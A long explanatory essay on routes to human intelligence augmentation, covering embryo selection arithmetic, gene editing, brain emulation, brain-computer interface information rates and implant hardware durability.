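A memory prosthesis is an implant that helps the brain store a memory as it forms. It works in the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. Signals there pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. Researchers record from both while a patient does a memory task, then fit a model that predicts CA1 activity from CA3 activity when the patient remembers successfully. When the patient next sees something to remember, a computer calculates the pattern that CA1 should produce, and electrodes deliver that pattern to CA1.

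In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported testing this in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. The patients remembered more with the calculated stimulation than without it. In later work, the group tried fixed patterns, each meant to stand for a category of picture, such as animals or buildings. Memory improved in some cases and got worse in others, but improvements were more common, especially among patients whose memory was poor to begin with.

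Nobody has shown that brain implants improve memory in healthy people, and nobody is likely to soon, because doctors have no medical reason to put electrodes in healthy brains. The patients' results may well overstate the benefit to healthy people, since a poor memory leaves more room for improvement. A user could switch the stimulation off at once, but removing the implant would require a second operation. For someone who only wants to keep more facts and pictures, a phone does much of the same job without surgery.

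### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Genetic routes mostly act on people who don't exist yet. IVF (in vitro fertilisation) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The couple then chooses the embryo with the best score for transfer. This selects among possible siblings and doesn't increase the ability of any of them.

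Parents can already buy predictions of their embryos' intelligence. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, the company Nucleus Genomics offers these predictions along with predictions of height and eye colour, and screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

The expected gain is the product of three numbers:

gain = expected best of *n* draws × spread among siblings × accuracy of the score

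The expected gain from embryo selection depends partly on the number of embryos. The highest of ten values drawn at random from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 1.16 for five draws and 1.87 for twenty.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, but siblings differ less than strangers do. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so among siblings it is 15 × √½, or about 10.6 points.

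Accuracy, finally, is how well a difference in score between siblings predicts a difference in IQ, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, measured it in about a thousand pairs of British fraternal twins. At age 25 it was 0.15. A couple with ten embryos can therefore expect

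1.54 × 10.6 × 0.15 = 2.4 IQ points

over an embryo picked at random. The uncertainty in the twin estimate stretches this to anything from about 1 to 4 points. For comparison, *Science fictions* notes that when one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

Companies tend to quote a different number. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, it is twice the expected gain, because parents who skip the test get an average embryo, and the average is halfway between the two. The gain would then be about 7 points. That is still three times the figure worked out above, and the accuracy of such predictions is disputed.

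### Do the scores hold up within families?

In Lin and colleagues' data, the score predicted adult IQ with an accuracy of 0.30 among unrelated people, but only half that between twins. The difference comes from things that whole families share. Well-off, educated parents may pass on both the variants in the score and a home that helps children do well on tests, so the score partly measures the home. They found that social class accounted for most of the difference. For adult height, by contrast, the score kept 87 per cent of its accuracy between twins. Lin and colleagues object to calling the family part "bias", since it does help predict which children in a population will struggle at school. But it doesn't help a couple choosing among their own embryos, because those would all grow up in the same home.

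A newer, proprietary score does much better. Its makers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found an accuracy of 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 between siblings, so the score kept nearly nine-tenths of its accuracy between siblings. A smaller sample of American children gave almost the same sibling result. The British test has only 13 questions, and people who retake it often get a different result, which makes any predictor look less accurate than it is. After correcting for that noise, the makers put the accuracy between siblings at 0.46.

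| Embryos to choose from | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain at accuracy 0.15 | Gain at accuracy 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 points | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.0 points | 9.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.2 points | 15.8 points |

The correction seems reasonable, since parents presumably care about their child's ability and not about one short test. *Science fictions* estimates that any such score could gain at most about 6 points from ten embryos, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.37. The uncorrected accuracy of 0.36 is just below that limit, and the corrected 0.46 is well above it. But the limit comes from test results, so noise in the tests may have lowered it too, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

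The newer estimate rests on more sibling pairs than the twin study, and it may be right. But its makers sell the score and won't publish how they built it. The journal accepted their results, though one of its three reviewers wanted them rejected for that reason. The makers do report that a score built from public data behaves similarly, which other researchers can check. Until someone with no product to sell has checked it, a buyer should probably plan on between 2 and 7 points.

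Real couples will usually get less than the formula gives. *Science fictions* calls ten healthy embryos "already quite optimistic". If the best embryo fails to implant, the couple moves on to the second best, which in a batch of ten lies only 1.0 standard deviations above the average. That cuts the expected gain by a third. A 2024 review, *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, likewise notes that published estimates for disease screening assume that things go well. The newer score is also less accurate outside the European populations it was built on, and works about two-thirds as well among African Americans.

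Polygenic screening isn't standard care anywhere in fertility medicine, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready, according to the May 2026 review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, Porneso (2026) describes scientists as divided. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) worries about access because some families are already buying a possible advantage that others can't afford.

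Embryo selection is also slow. A couple who chose an embryo this month would have a baby in the second half of 2027, and the child would reach adulthood in 2045. One commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that it would take 20 to 25 years for such a child to become an active researcher, which means around 2050. For a plan that needs abler people before someone builds a dangerous AI, the delay is probably a bigger problem than the size of the gain.

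### Going beyond the embryos a couple has

Having more embryos to choose from brings diminishing gains. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight hopes for in vitro gametogenesis, which means growing eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory. A couple could then have hundreds of embryos. But going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain from choosing the best one, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best so far.

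Benson-Tilsen's preferred route, which he calls "the way that will work," gets around this by building a genome with far more favourable variants than any embryo would have by chance. Scientists might edit stem cells, pick the best chromosomes from several cells, or put cells through repeated rounds of recombination and selection in a dish. They would then turn the result into an embryo.

He supposes that one of these methods produces a genome whose polygenic score is 10 standard deviations above average. Existing scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least a third (the square root of 12 per cent is 0.35). He concludes that the genome would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

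The dispute over prediction within families matters far more here than it did for a choice among ten embryos. The 12 per cent refers to prediction across the population. The same genome would yield 22 points at the accuracy Lin and colleagues found between twins, and 54 at the newer score's uncorrected 0.36. Both figures assume that the effects keep adding up far outside the observed range. Lin and colleagues saw no sign of the effects levelling off among their twins, but nobody in a sample of a few thousand comes near ten standard deviations. Even the full 50 points would bring the child of average parents less than halfway to Benson-Tilsen's target.

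The biology isn't ready either. A cell's DNA carries chemical marks that determine which genes are active, and a sperm, egg or early embryo needs the right ones to develop into a healthy child. Nobody knows how to set these marks reliably in a cell grown this way, which Benson-Tilsen considers the main bottleneck. Anomaly says editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". A mistake would last the child's whole life and could pass to the next generation.

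Benson-Tilsen also admits that the child can't consent and that the politics are worse than for any other route. In a later post, *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, he adds that the method helps only future children and is harder to improve by trial and error than an engineering method, because each trial takes a childhood. He still favours it, partly because the same techniques would reduce disease.

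### How much room an adult brain leaves

Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait. An editing tool sent into the brain would switch many genetic variants to the versions associated with higher IQ. According to Benson-Tilsen, delivery is difficult, the editing tools damage DNA, and the effect would be much weaker than in an embryo. It would be weaker because many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood, the periods when a child's brain learns most easily have passed, and many cells would never receive the edits. His "optimistic ceiling," which he offers as a guess, is an increase of 2 or 3 standard deviations. That would be a very large change, but no one has tried the method in a person.

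A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, an essay that calls for brain-computer interfaces as an answer to AI, argues that big gains from adult enhancement of any kind look "tricky". Much of the difference in ability between people, the commenter says, arises while the brain is first developing, partly through genes that are active only then. The same commenter points out that genetic engineering of future children would take decades. Together these points suggest that neither route would produce large gains soon.

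Most genes are still active somewhere in the adult brain, as supporters of adult editing point out. But a gene can be active in an adult and still have had its most important effects in the womb, so this activity doesn't show that editing the gene in adulthood would make much difference.

The objection is strongest against gene editing and drugs, which try to give an adult what a luckier embryo would have had. It applies less to methods that add something no brain has ever had. Benson-Tilsen discusses implants that would link distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, with fast artificial wiring. About half the human brain consists of long-distance wiring, so communication between regions is probably important for thought. He estimates that a large effect would need more than a million connections. Present implants provide fewer than ten thousand and kill neurons when inserted. Linking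 two people might need a hundred times fewer connections than linking parts of one brain.

He is less hopeful about connecting a brain to an ordinary computer, because nobody knows what the computer should do with the signals to make someone a better thinker. A commenter who spent several years researching enhancement before moving to AI alignment replies that he underrates these interfaces. The commenter says human experiments have been very cautious and have stayed in brain areas that handle the senses and movement, which have little to do with intelligence. So the lack of results so far is weak evidence either way.

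The same commenter is more pessimistic about adding brain tissue. Benson-Tilsen suggests growing more than a hundred million neurons in a dish and transplanting them. Nobody can yet grow neurons of good enough quality, and the surgery would be risky. But the commenter thinks the main difficulty would be wiring the new neurons correctly. When injured people regrow connections, the new ones sometimes make things worse, and badly connected neurons do more harm than missing ones.

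*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares brain-machine interfaces, organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells) and a hybrid of the two. Kitamura proposes the hybrid. The comparison is based on a mathematical model, not on experiments. The model assumes that a natural brain has a fixed capacity and that either machines or tissue can add as much as the user wants.

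Interfaces, organoids and hybrids of the two differ in how they affect consent. Kitamura assumes that a decision is the user's own only if the user's brain does the processing that makes it valid. A brain can exchange only so much information with a machine, so a more powerful machine doesn't increase the number of such decisions the user can make. An organoid counts as part of the brain and so increases that number, but the larger it grows, the greater the risk that the user becomes somebody else. A hybrid gets some of its capacity from the machine, so it needs less tissue for the same total capacity and carries less of that risk. Kitamura concludes that as AI improves exponentially, interfaces alone will stop being enough and people will have to add tissue.

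This conclusion depends heavily on how Kitamura set up the model. The model limits traffic between the brain and the machine but not between the brain and the organoid, though the tissue would need connections too. With the same limit on both, much of the organoid's advantage would disappear. The hybrid's risk to identity also keeps growing as AI does, only more slowly. Still, Kitamura is right to separate how much a combined system can process from how much its user can decide. Anyone who wants augmentation to keep people in charge needs users to be able to decide more, but most proposals promise only that the system will process more.

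### Running a brain on a computer

In whole brain emulation, scientists would record how a brain behaves, map its wiring, and build a working copy in software that they could speed up, duplicate and perhaps improve. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, write that a simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up something plausible, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

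Brain emulation research has made considerable progress with small animals since an earlier roadmap in 2008. Researchers have full wiring diagrams for the worm *C. elegans* and for adult fruit flies. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes, and no one has recorded every signal from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

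Research on the worm *C. elegans* is a reason for caution about whole brain emulation. Scientists mapped the worm's wiring nearly forty years ago, but the best emulation reproduces basic movements and can't learn, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical analysis from 2026. Nearly all current models share this defect because they keep the strength of every connection fixed. An emulation of a human brain built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. To build one that could, researchers would need to know how connections change over hours and days. The methods that show individual connections in detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to observe the same connection twice.

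Mapping even a mouse brain would be a huge project. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million to image one and another $7–21 billion for people to check the wiring, though AI is quickly reducing the amount of checking they need to do. For a human brain, Schons has suggested a date in the late 2040s and a cost of tens of billions of dollars, on optimistic assumptions and with a possible error of 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of a few decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter* estimates that a finished emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. At its top speed of five times a human's, that is $4,000 to $16,000 for each hour's worth of human thought.

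The scan requires slicing the brain after death, so someone who hopes to benefit personally from emulation would gain nothing while alive, and engineering cannot settle whether the copy is the same person. Emulation could also backfire as a response to AI. Benson-Tilsen and the commenter on *We have to Upgrade* point out that scientists who understood parts of the brain well enough to copy them might use that knowledge to build more powerful AI before they emulated anyone.

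### The routes side by side

The times below are measured from the decision to use a route. They don't include the time needed to invent a route that doesn't exist yet.

| Route | Mechanism | Gain shown in healthy people | Time to effect | Who could have it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Software does part of the task | None to large, depending on the task | Same day | Almost anyone | Yes, apart from lost skills |
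| Drugs | Change alertness and attention | Small | Hours | Many adults, where doctors and the law allow | Mostly; the effect wears off |
| Non-invasive stimulation | Makes brain cells more or less likely to fire | Small and inconsistent | Minutes to weeks | Many adults | Mostly; the effect fades |
| Memory prosthesis | Stimulates the hippocampus in calculated patterns | None; tested only in patients | After surgery and fitting | A few patients in trials | Switches off; removal needs surgery |
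| Embryo selection | Parents pick the embryo with the best score | None measured; about 2 to 7 IQ points expected from ten embryos | About 20 years | Couples who have IVF and can pay | No |
| Building or editing an embryo's genome | Adds many favourable variants | None | About 20 years, once the method exists | Nobody yet | No |
| Editing adult brain cells | Changes variants in living neurons | None | Unknown | Nobody yet | Probably not |
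| Linking brains or brain regions | Implants carry signals between areas | None | Unknown | Nobody yet | Partly; surgery may leave damage |
| Added brain tissue | Transplants or organoids add neurons | None | Unknown | Nobody yet | Probably not |
| Brain emulation | Software copy of a scanned brain | None | Late 2040s at best | Nobody yet | No; the scan destroys the brain |

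## How much information a brain interface has to carry

People who hope to keep pace with AI through brain-computer interfaces mostly want a faster connection. How fast it has to be depends on how much a person has to send, and Elon Musk thinks people have far more to send than their fingers or voice can carry. In August 2024, he said that a person communicates at less than 1 bit per second, averaged over a day (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said this would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI that can send terabits per second. He expected Neuralink's users to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million in five years.

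Musk's average is roughly right. A day has 86,400 seconds, and an English word carries about 5 bits by the method explained below, so a person would need to produce some 17,000 words a day to average 1 bit per second. But a fast typist could type that many in under two and a half hours. If slow output held people back, they would presumably spend more of the day typing and speaking. The average is low mostly because it includes the hours when people sleep, listen or have nothing to say, so a better test is how fast they can communicate when they try.

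### Counting a person's bits

The Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) did this test in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* using only other people's data. According to Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they searched decades of studies, popular articles and Guinness World Records for tasks that people do at full speed.

For each task, they asked how many different things the person might do in the next second, counting only differences that matter to the task. A typist who presses the wrong key has changed the text, but one who presses the right key slightly harder has not. In symbols, the information is

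I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, a measure of how uncertain an observer is about the next action. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It is zero if the person makes no mistakes.

An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 a second, at about 5 characters a word. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry 5 or 6 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can guess most letters from the ones before, and each character carries only about 1 bit. The typist's rate is therefore

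2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

In simpler terms, Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Typists depend on the predictability of text, and they slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

Other tasks give similar figures. Memory champions take in binary digits at 4.9 bits per second. People who press a key to match a flashing light manage about 5, top Tetris players about 7, and people moving their arms quickly between targets 10 to 12. The highest rates are for reading, at 28 to 45, and for recognising objects, at 30 to 50. The rates therefore range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and "10" is a round number for the lower half of that range. Zheng and Meister say that many of their estimates are accurate only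 to within a factor of 2.

Their table gives two rates for speech. The formula used for typing gives 13 bits per second at 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for a narrator. A study of 17 languages gives 39, because it multiplies the rate of speech by each language's information density and leaves in much of the redundancy that the typing formula removes. The true figure is probably closer to 13, and the 39 for speech is not comparable with the 10 for typing.

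These rates alone don't show whether the body or the mind is the slow part. The best evidence comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. They study the cube first and turn it afterwards, so the two stages can be timed separately. In one record solve, the player took about 5.5 seconds to memorize one of roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, which is 11.8 bits per second. Turning the cube took about as long, but it should have taken much longer if slow hands were the main limit. Speakers also slow down at unexpected words, which suggests that the amount of information limits their speed more than the movement of the tongue does.

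Zheng and Meister therefore predict that if Musk connected his brain to a computer, he would communicate at about 10 bits per second, and they say he could use a telephone instead.

### The same formula for implants

Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, talks through an experimental implant at about 56 words a minute. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he has used it independently for two years. The typist's formula gives

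(56 ÷ 60) × 5 × 1 = 4.7 bits per second

This is a little under half the typist's rate. The formula works for anything that produces English text, so it allows a fair comparison between several interfaces.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator speaking aloud | 160 | 13.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speech implant (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 | 4.7 |
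| Neuralink users typing with imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |

The Neuralink figure comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which also gives Neuralink's target of 140 words a minute, or 11.7 bits per second. Reaching that would be a great success for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would still be faster talking.

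### Why the companies' figures don't compare

Neuralink usually quotes a different number. According to Neuralink's *Play Webgrid*, trial participants have passed 10 bits per second in a game in which they click targets on a grid. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, from a fan site, traces this kind of score to a Stanford group led by Krishna Shenoy. The rate is

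B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

where N is the number of possible targets. A 35-by-35 grid has 1,225 of them, so each correct click counts for about 10.3 bits, and a score of 10 means roughly one correct click a second.

If the user clicked letters on a screen at that pace, he would write 12 words a minute, which is 1 bit per second by the typist's formula. He could hit larger keys faster, but ElonX reports that people in such studies rarely exceed 40 correct characters a minute. The grid score is ten times higher because each target is random, while the next letter in English is mostly predictable. The grid test is much closer to the laboratory pointing tasks than to typing.

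By that standard, Neuralink's users are doing well. The *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that the first participant scored 4.6 in his first session and later 8.0, while the company's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* lists personal bests for six participants, from 4.93 to 10.39. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a score of 11.32, according to *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026). The best implant users now match ordinary mouse users but still fall short of 17.1, the best score by a Neuralink employee with a mouse.

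Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, advertises more than 200 bits per second. Paradromics' *Think Fast* describes this as over 20 times faster than Neuralink's first results. But the test subjects were sheep, and nobody controlled anything at that rate.

The figure comes from a benchmark called SONIC. Researchers play rapid sequences of pure tones to a sheep, record from its auditory cortex, and have software guess which tones it heard. The rate is the mutual information between the tones played and the tones guessed, which measures how much the guesses reveal about the tones played. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 201.9 bits per second for one sheep and 230.1 for another, nine to ten months after surgery. Each tone lasted about 10 milliseconds. If there were no gaps between tones, the sheep heard about 100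 a second, and the software recovered about 2 bits from each, equivalent to telling four tones apart without error.

Paradromics also used the tones to send text that the sheep had no part in choosing, with five tones for each letter. At the same pace, this makes 20 letters a second, or 20 bits per second by the typist's formula, a tenth of the advertised figure.

SONIC is still a sensible test of hardware. The preprint that introduced it, *SONIC*, treats the brain and the device together as a noisy channel and measures how much information gets through. A cursor task can't show this, because the rate is limited by how quickly a person can find each target and decide to click on it. Paradromics says it designed the benchmark to have a much higher ceiling. The test shows that the device can carry 200 bits per second out of a brain when the information enters as sound from a loudspeaker. Nobody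 has tested whether a person can supply information at these rates.

Scores for speech implants have a further problem. Many use Wolpaw's formula for the information in one attempt:

I = log₂ V + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) ÷ (V − 1)]

V is the number of words or symbols the device knows, and P is the chance that it picks the right one. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, criticise the assumptions behind such measures, including that all characters are equally likely. The formula also ignores words the user wants to say but the device doesn't know. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, therefore multiply the information by the chance that the device knows the word.

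If a user might want any of 1,000 equally likely words, a device that covers 50 of them and never makes a mistake conveys 0.28 bits per intended word, while one that covers all 1,000 and is right half the time conveys 3.98. By the same measure, a 50-word implant system from 2021 conveyed 4.7 per cent of the information in everyday spoken English, and a 125,000-word system from 2024 conveyed 93.7 per cent. The 2021 system conveyed 30.7 per cent when tested against a small vocabulary intended for people who rely on communication aids. A bit rate for speech therefore means little unless the seller also states which words the user is assumed to need.

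### What the camera has to see

Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, accepts part of Zheng and Meister's argument, even though his company sells high-rate implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he writes that their analysis undermines the idea that a faster connection would let people transcend their limits. If they are right, our thinking may be the part that most needs replacing. But he doesn't accept that a slow mind needs only a simple implant.

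He compares an implant to a speed camera. A licence plate holds only a few characters, but a camera with eight pixels couldn't read it. Similarly, a person may decide things at 10 bits per second, but the decision is buried in the noisy activity of many cells. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, agrees that recovering a slow intention reliably may require far more raw data than the intention itself contains. Neuralink's implant collects about 200 million bits per second and can transmit about 1 million by Bluetooth, according to ElonX, to produce a cursor score of about 10.

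This seems right, and it means a specification needs separate figures for what the device records and what the user gets out. Spare recording capacity also lets designers reduce errors or delay. In the sheep, the rate stayed above 100 bits per second when the researchers cut the delay from 56 milliseconds to 11. Delay matters a lot in some uses. For example, Paradromics found that a Super Mario game became clumsy with 200 milliseconds of added delay and unplayable with 500.

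Angle's other argument is about experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a screen shows a cat or a dog and the player throws a basketball into the left or right hoop. The choice carries one bit of information. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, and would score just as well, but would miss what makes the game fun. Similarly, Angle argues that AI copilots can take over most of a movement, but the user loses agency, the sense of being the one who acts.

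He also calculates that describing a person's posture takes 465 bits per second, counting 14 joints with 10 possible positions each, ten times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465). This repeats the mistake of counting the keys on the keyboard by treating every posture as equally likely, although a raised arm will probably still be raised a tenth of a second later. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* claims that people limited to 10 bits per second couldn't manage everyday tasks such as playing the piano. But Zheng and Meister apply that limit only to the "inner brain", which makes the choices, and not to the "outer brain", which handles the senses and muscles at far higher rates.

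The argument from experience doesn't depend on the figure of 465. Someone who has lost the use of her arms may want to throw the ball herself, and a device that carries only one bit per throw wouldn't let her do that. But a healthy person can already throw the ball, so the argument supports building high-rate implants only for patients.

### Objections to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the findings were "airtight" for conscious tasks but that unconscious processes such as walking might show much higher rates (summarised in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025)). Meister grants that this is possible in principle but says he knows of no counterexample. The objection may not matter much for augmentation, because people who want to keep up with AI want to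 reason and decide faster, and Sauerbrei accepts the findings for conscious tasks like these.

Jiang raises the more serious difficulty that every measurement so far has gone through a natural body, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that never leaves it. The blindfolded cubers count against this, since they move little for most of the time they spend looking at the cube, but they still have to show what they saw by turning it. Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at Caltech, suspects that experiments have not yet shown what the inner brain can do, and suggests studying experts at much harder tasks.

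Information rates also don't measure how good a thought is. A sentence that took a year of research carries no more information, by this measure, than small talk of the same length and predictability. So even if an implant raised someone's rate, she might only be saying more. Musk partly concedes this, since he expects people with faster connections to become "far more verbose".

### If thinking is the slow part

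Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get around the limit. If he is right, a healthy person has little to gain from a faster output channel, because she can already type at 10 bits per second and speak at 13. Even if the true ceiling were 50, the highest figure in Zheng and Meister's table, a perfect implant would be only about four times faster than speech, while Musk's megabit per second would be about 75,000 times faster. She might still like the convenience of writing silently or without her hands.

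The limit also makes it less likely that implants could cut each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, as Buterin hopes. An implant can save the time it takes to move a hand. But at the 5 bits per second of the key-pressing experiments, a yes-or-no choice takes about 200 milliseconds, and judging a page of an AI's work takes as long as reading it.

A designer could try to get around this by having the implant send thoughts before the user has settled on them. Jiang points out that the brain prepares words the user never says and movements she then cancels, and better recording would pick up more of these. They become her statements only when she confirms them, which takes time. If the device skips confirmation to go faster, she loses some control over what it sends.

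People who mainly want to keep making the decisions have less reason to worry about bandwidth. Ashby's one-bit choice of a plumber led his secretary to make 15.6 bits of selection, and a few words typed to an AI can lead it to make far more. The difficulty is knowing which words to type, and a faster channel doesn't help with that. Implants that link parts of the brain to one another might help, because they aim to change the thinking itself, but no one has shown that they work.

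A reasonable requirement for output is 10 to 50 bits per second of text or commands that the user has confirmed, with few errors and a short delay. Setting it much higher should first require evidence that a person can produce output that fast. The test would need an implant with the capacity Paradromics measured in sheep, a user with months of practice, and a task that doesn't make her wait for a target to appear. If her rate levels off while the implant still has unused capacity, adding electrodes won't increase it.

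## Hardware: what the device has to do and how long it has to last

A brain interface has to transmit data quickly and pick up a clear signal for years without heating or scarring the brain. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept a device that wears out or loses part of its signal, because the alternative may be a stick held in the mouth. A healthy buyer has working hands, so she should ask for a device that lasts longer and keeps more of its signal.

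### What the hardware needs

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron can record that neuron's individual pulses, while one further away records the combined signal of many neurons. The combined signal may be enough to tell that someone is trying to close her hand, but telling which finger she means to move usually takes a more detailed recording.

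The device also has to cover enough of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by a company that wants to replace electrodes with ultrasound, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of it. That would be 860,000 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, or 860 per electrode, so the real share is probably far smaller. Low coverage matters little for moving a cursor, because the neurons that control the hand sit close together. Reasoning draws on areas all over the brain, and nobody knows how many of them a device would have to reach.

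Delay is easier, because the electrodes tested in sheep already work well below the 200 milliseconds that make a video game clumsy.

Power is a harder limit, because nearly all the electricity an implant uses turns into heat. Designers commonly limit warming in the nearby tissue to about 1°C. Neuralink's implant can transmit only about a two-hundredth of the data it collects, so it has to compress or discard the rest inside the head. An implant with ten times as many channels would need much more efficient chips or a way to discard even more data.

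The alternative to a wireless link is a plug through the skin. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reviews BrainGate, an American research programme that uses such plugs. Irritated skin around the plug or the incision accounted for 35 of its 68 device-related problems. A radio link avoids the plug but could let strangers access the implant. The implant has to reject unauthorised commands and do nothing harmful if the connection drops. These safeguards matter most for implants that stimulate the brain, since whoever controls one can change what the user feels.

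The signal also has to last. *Slow Firing Single Units Are Essential for Optimal Decoding of Silent Speech* (2022) sets 50 years as the minimum for a long-term implant and cites a finding that the most common type of penetrating electrode loses the signal from 85 per cent of its single neurons within three years. An implant can keep working after such losses if the decoder, the software that turns brain signals into commands, uses the combined activity of many neurons.

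A device that doesn't last 50 years needs replacing, and each replacement adds surgical risk. For electrodes on the brain's surface, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* (2026) gives rates of 1–3 per cent for infection, 0–4 per cent for bleeding with symptoms, and below 1 per cent for permanent neurological damage. Suppose a buyer gets her first implant at 30 and each one lasts five years. She will have had ten operations before she turns 80. If each carries a 1 per cent risk of a serious complication, her chance of at least one complication is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. She may also want to upgrade sooner. Vance observes in *The Merge* that the first person to get a Neuralink implant was by definition getting the worst one the company would ever make.

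### The main kinds of device

The *Utah array* is the penetrating electrode with the longest record. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* describes it as a 4 mm square of silicon with 100 needles, 96 of them active, each 1.5 mm long. BrainGate has implanted these arrays since 2004. Xing and colleagues report on 14 participants who had them for an average of 872 days. The participants had 68 device-related problems, about two per person per year. Six were serious, or one for every five and a half person-years of use. None was a deep infection that needed hospital treatment. Eight participants used the system for more than two years and two for more than five, according to Massachusetts General Hospital.

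One likely reason the signals fade is that the brain moves and a block of silicon doesn't bend with it. *Finite element model predicts micromotion-induced strain profiles* (2025) calculated how much these small movements would stretch the surrounding tissue. The predicted strain was greatest around needles at the edges and corners, and in human motor arrays the needles with more predicted strain had weaker signals. The strain itself was not measured, so this evidence is only suggestive. When researchers examined 980 electrodes from arrays removed from three people, they found damaged coatings, insulation and tips, but for some electrode types the damage did not predict electrical performance well.

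Surface films lie on the brain or on the dura, the tough membrane around it, without piercing the cortex, and they record larger groups of neurons. Two people have used fully implanted versions at home, one for 5 years and the other for almost 7. The second, a woman in Utrecht, had no other way to start a conversation for more than 3 of those years. Her use declined after about year six and ended 7.5 years after surgery, when control became unreliable, though nobody found a fault in the device. The brain that a device records from can change too, perhaps especially in someone with a progressive disease.

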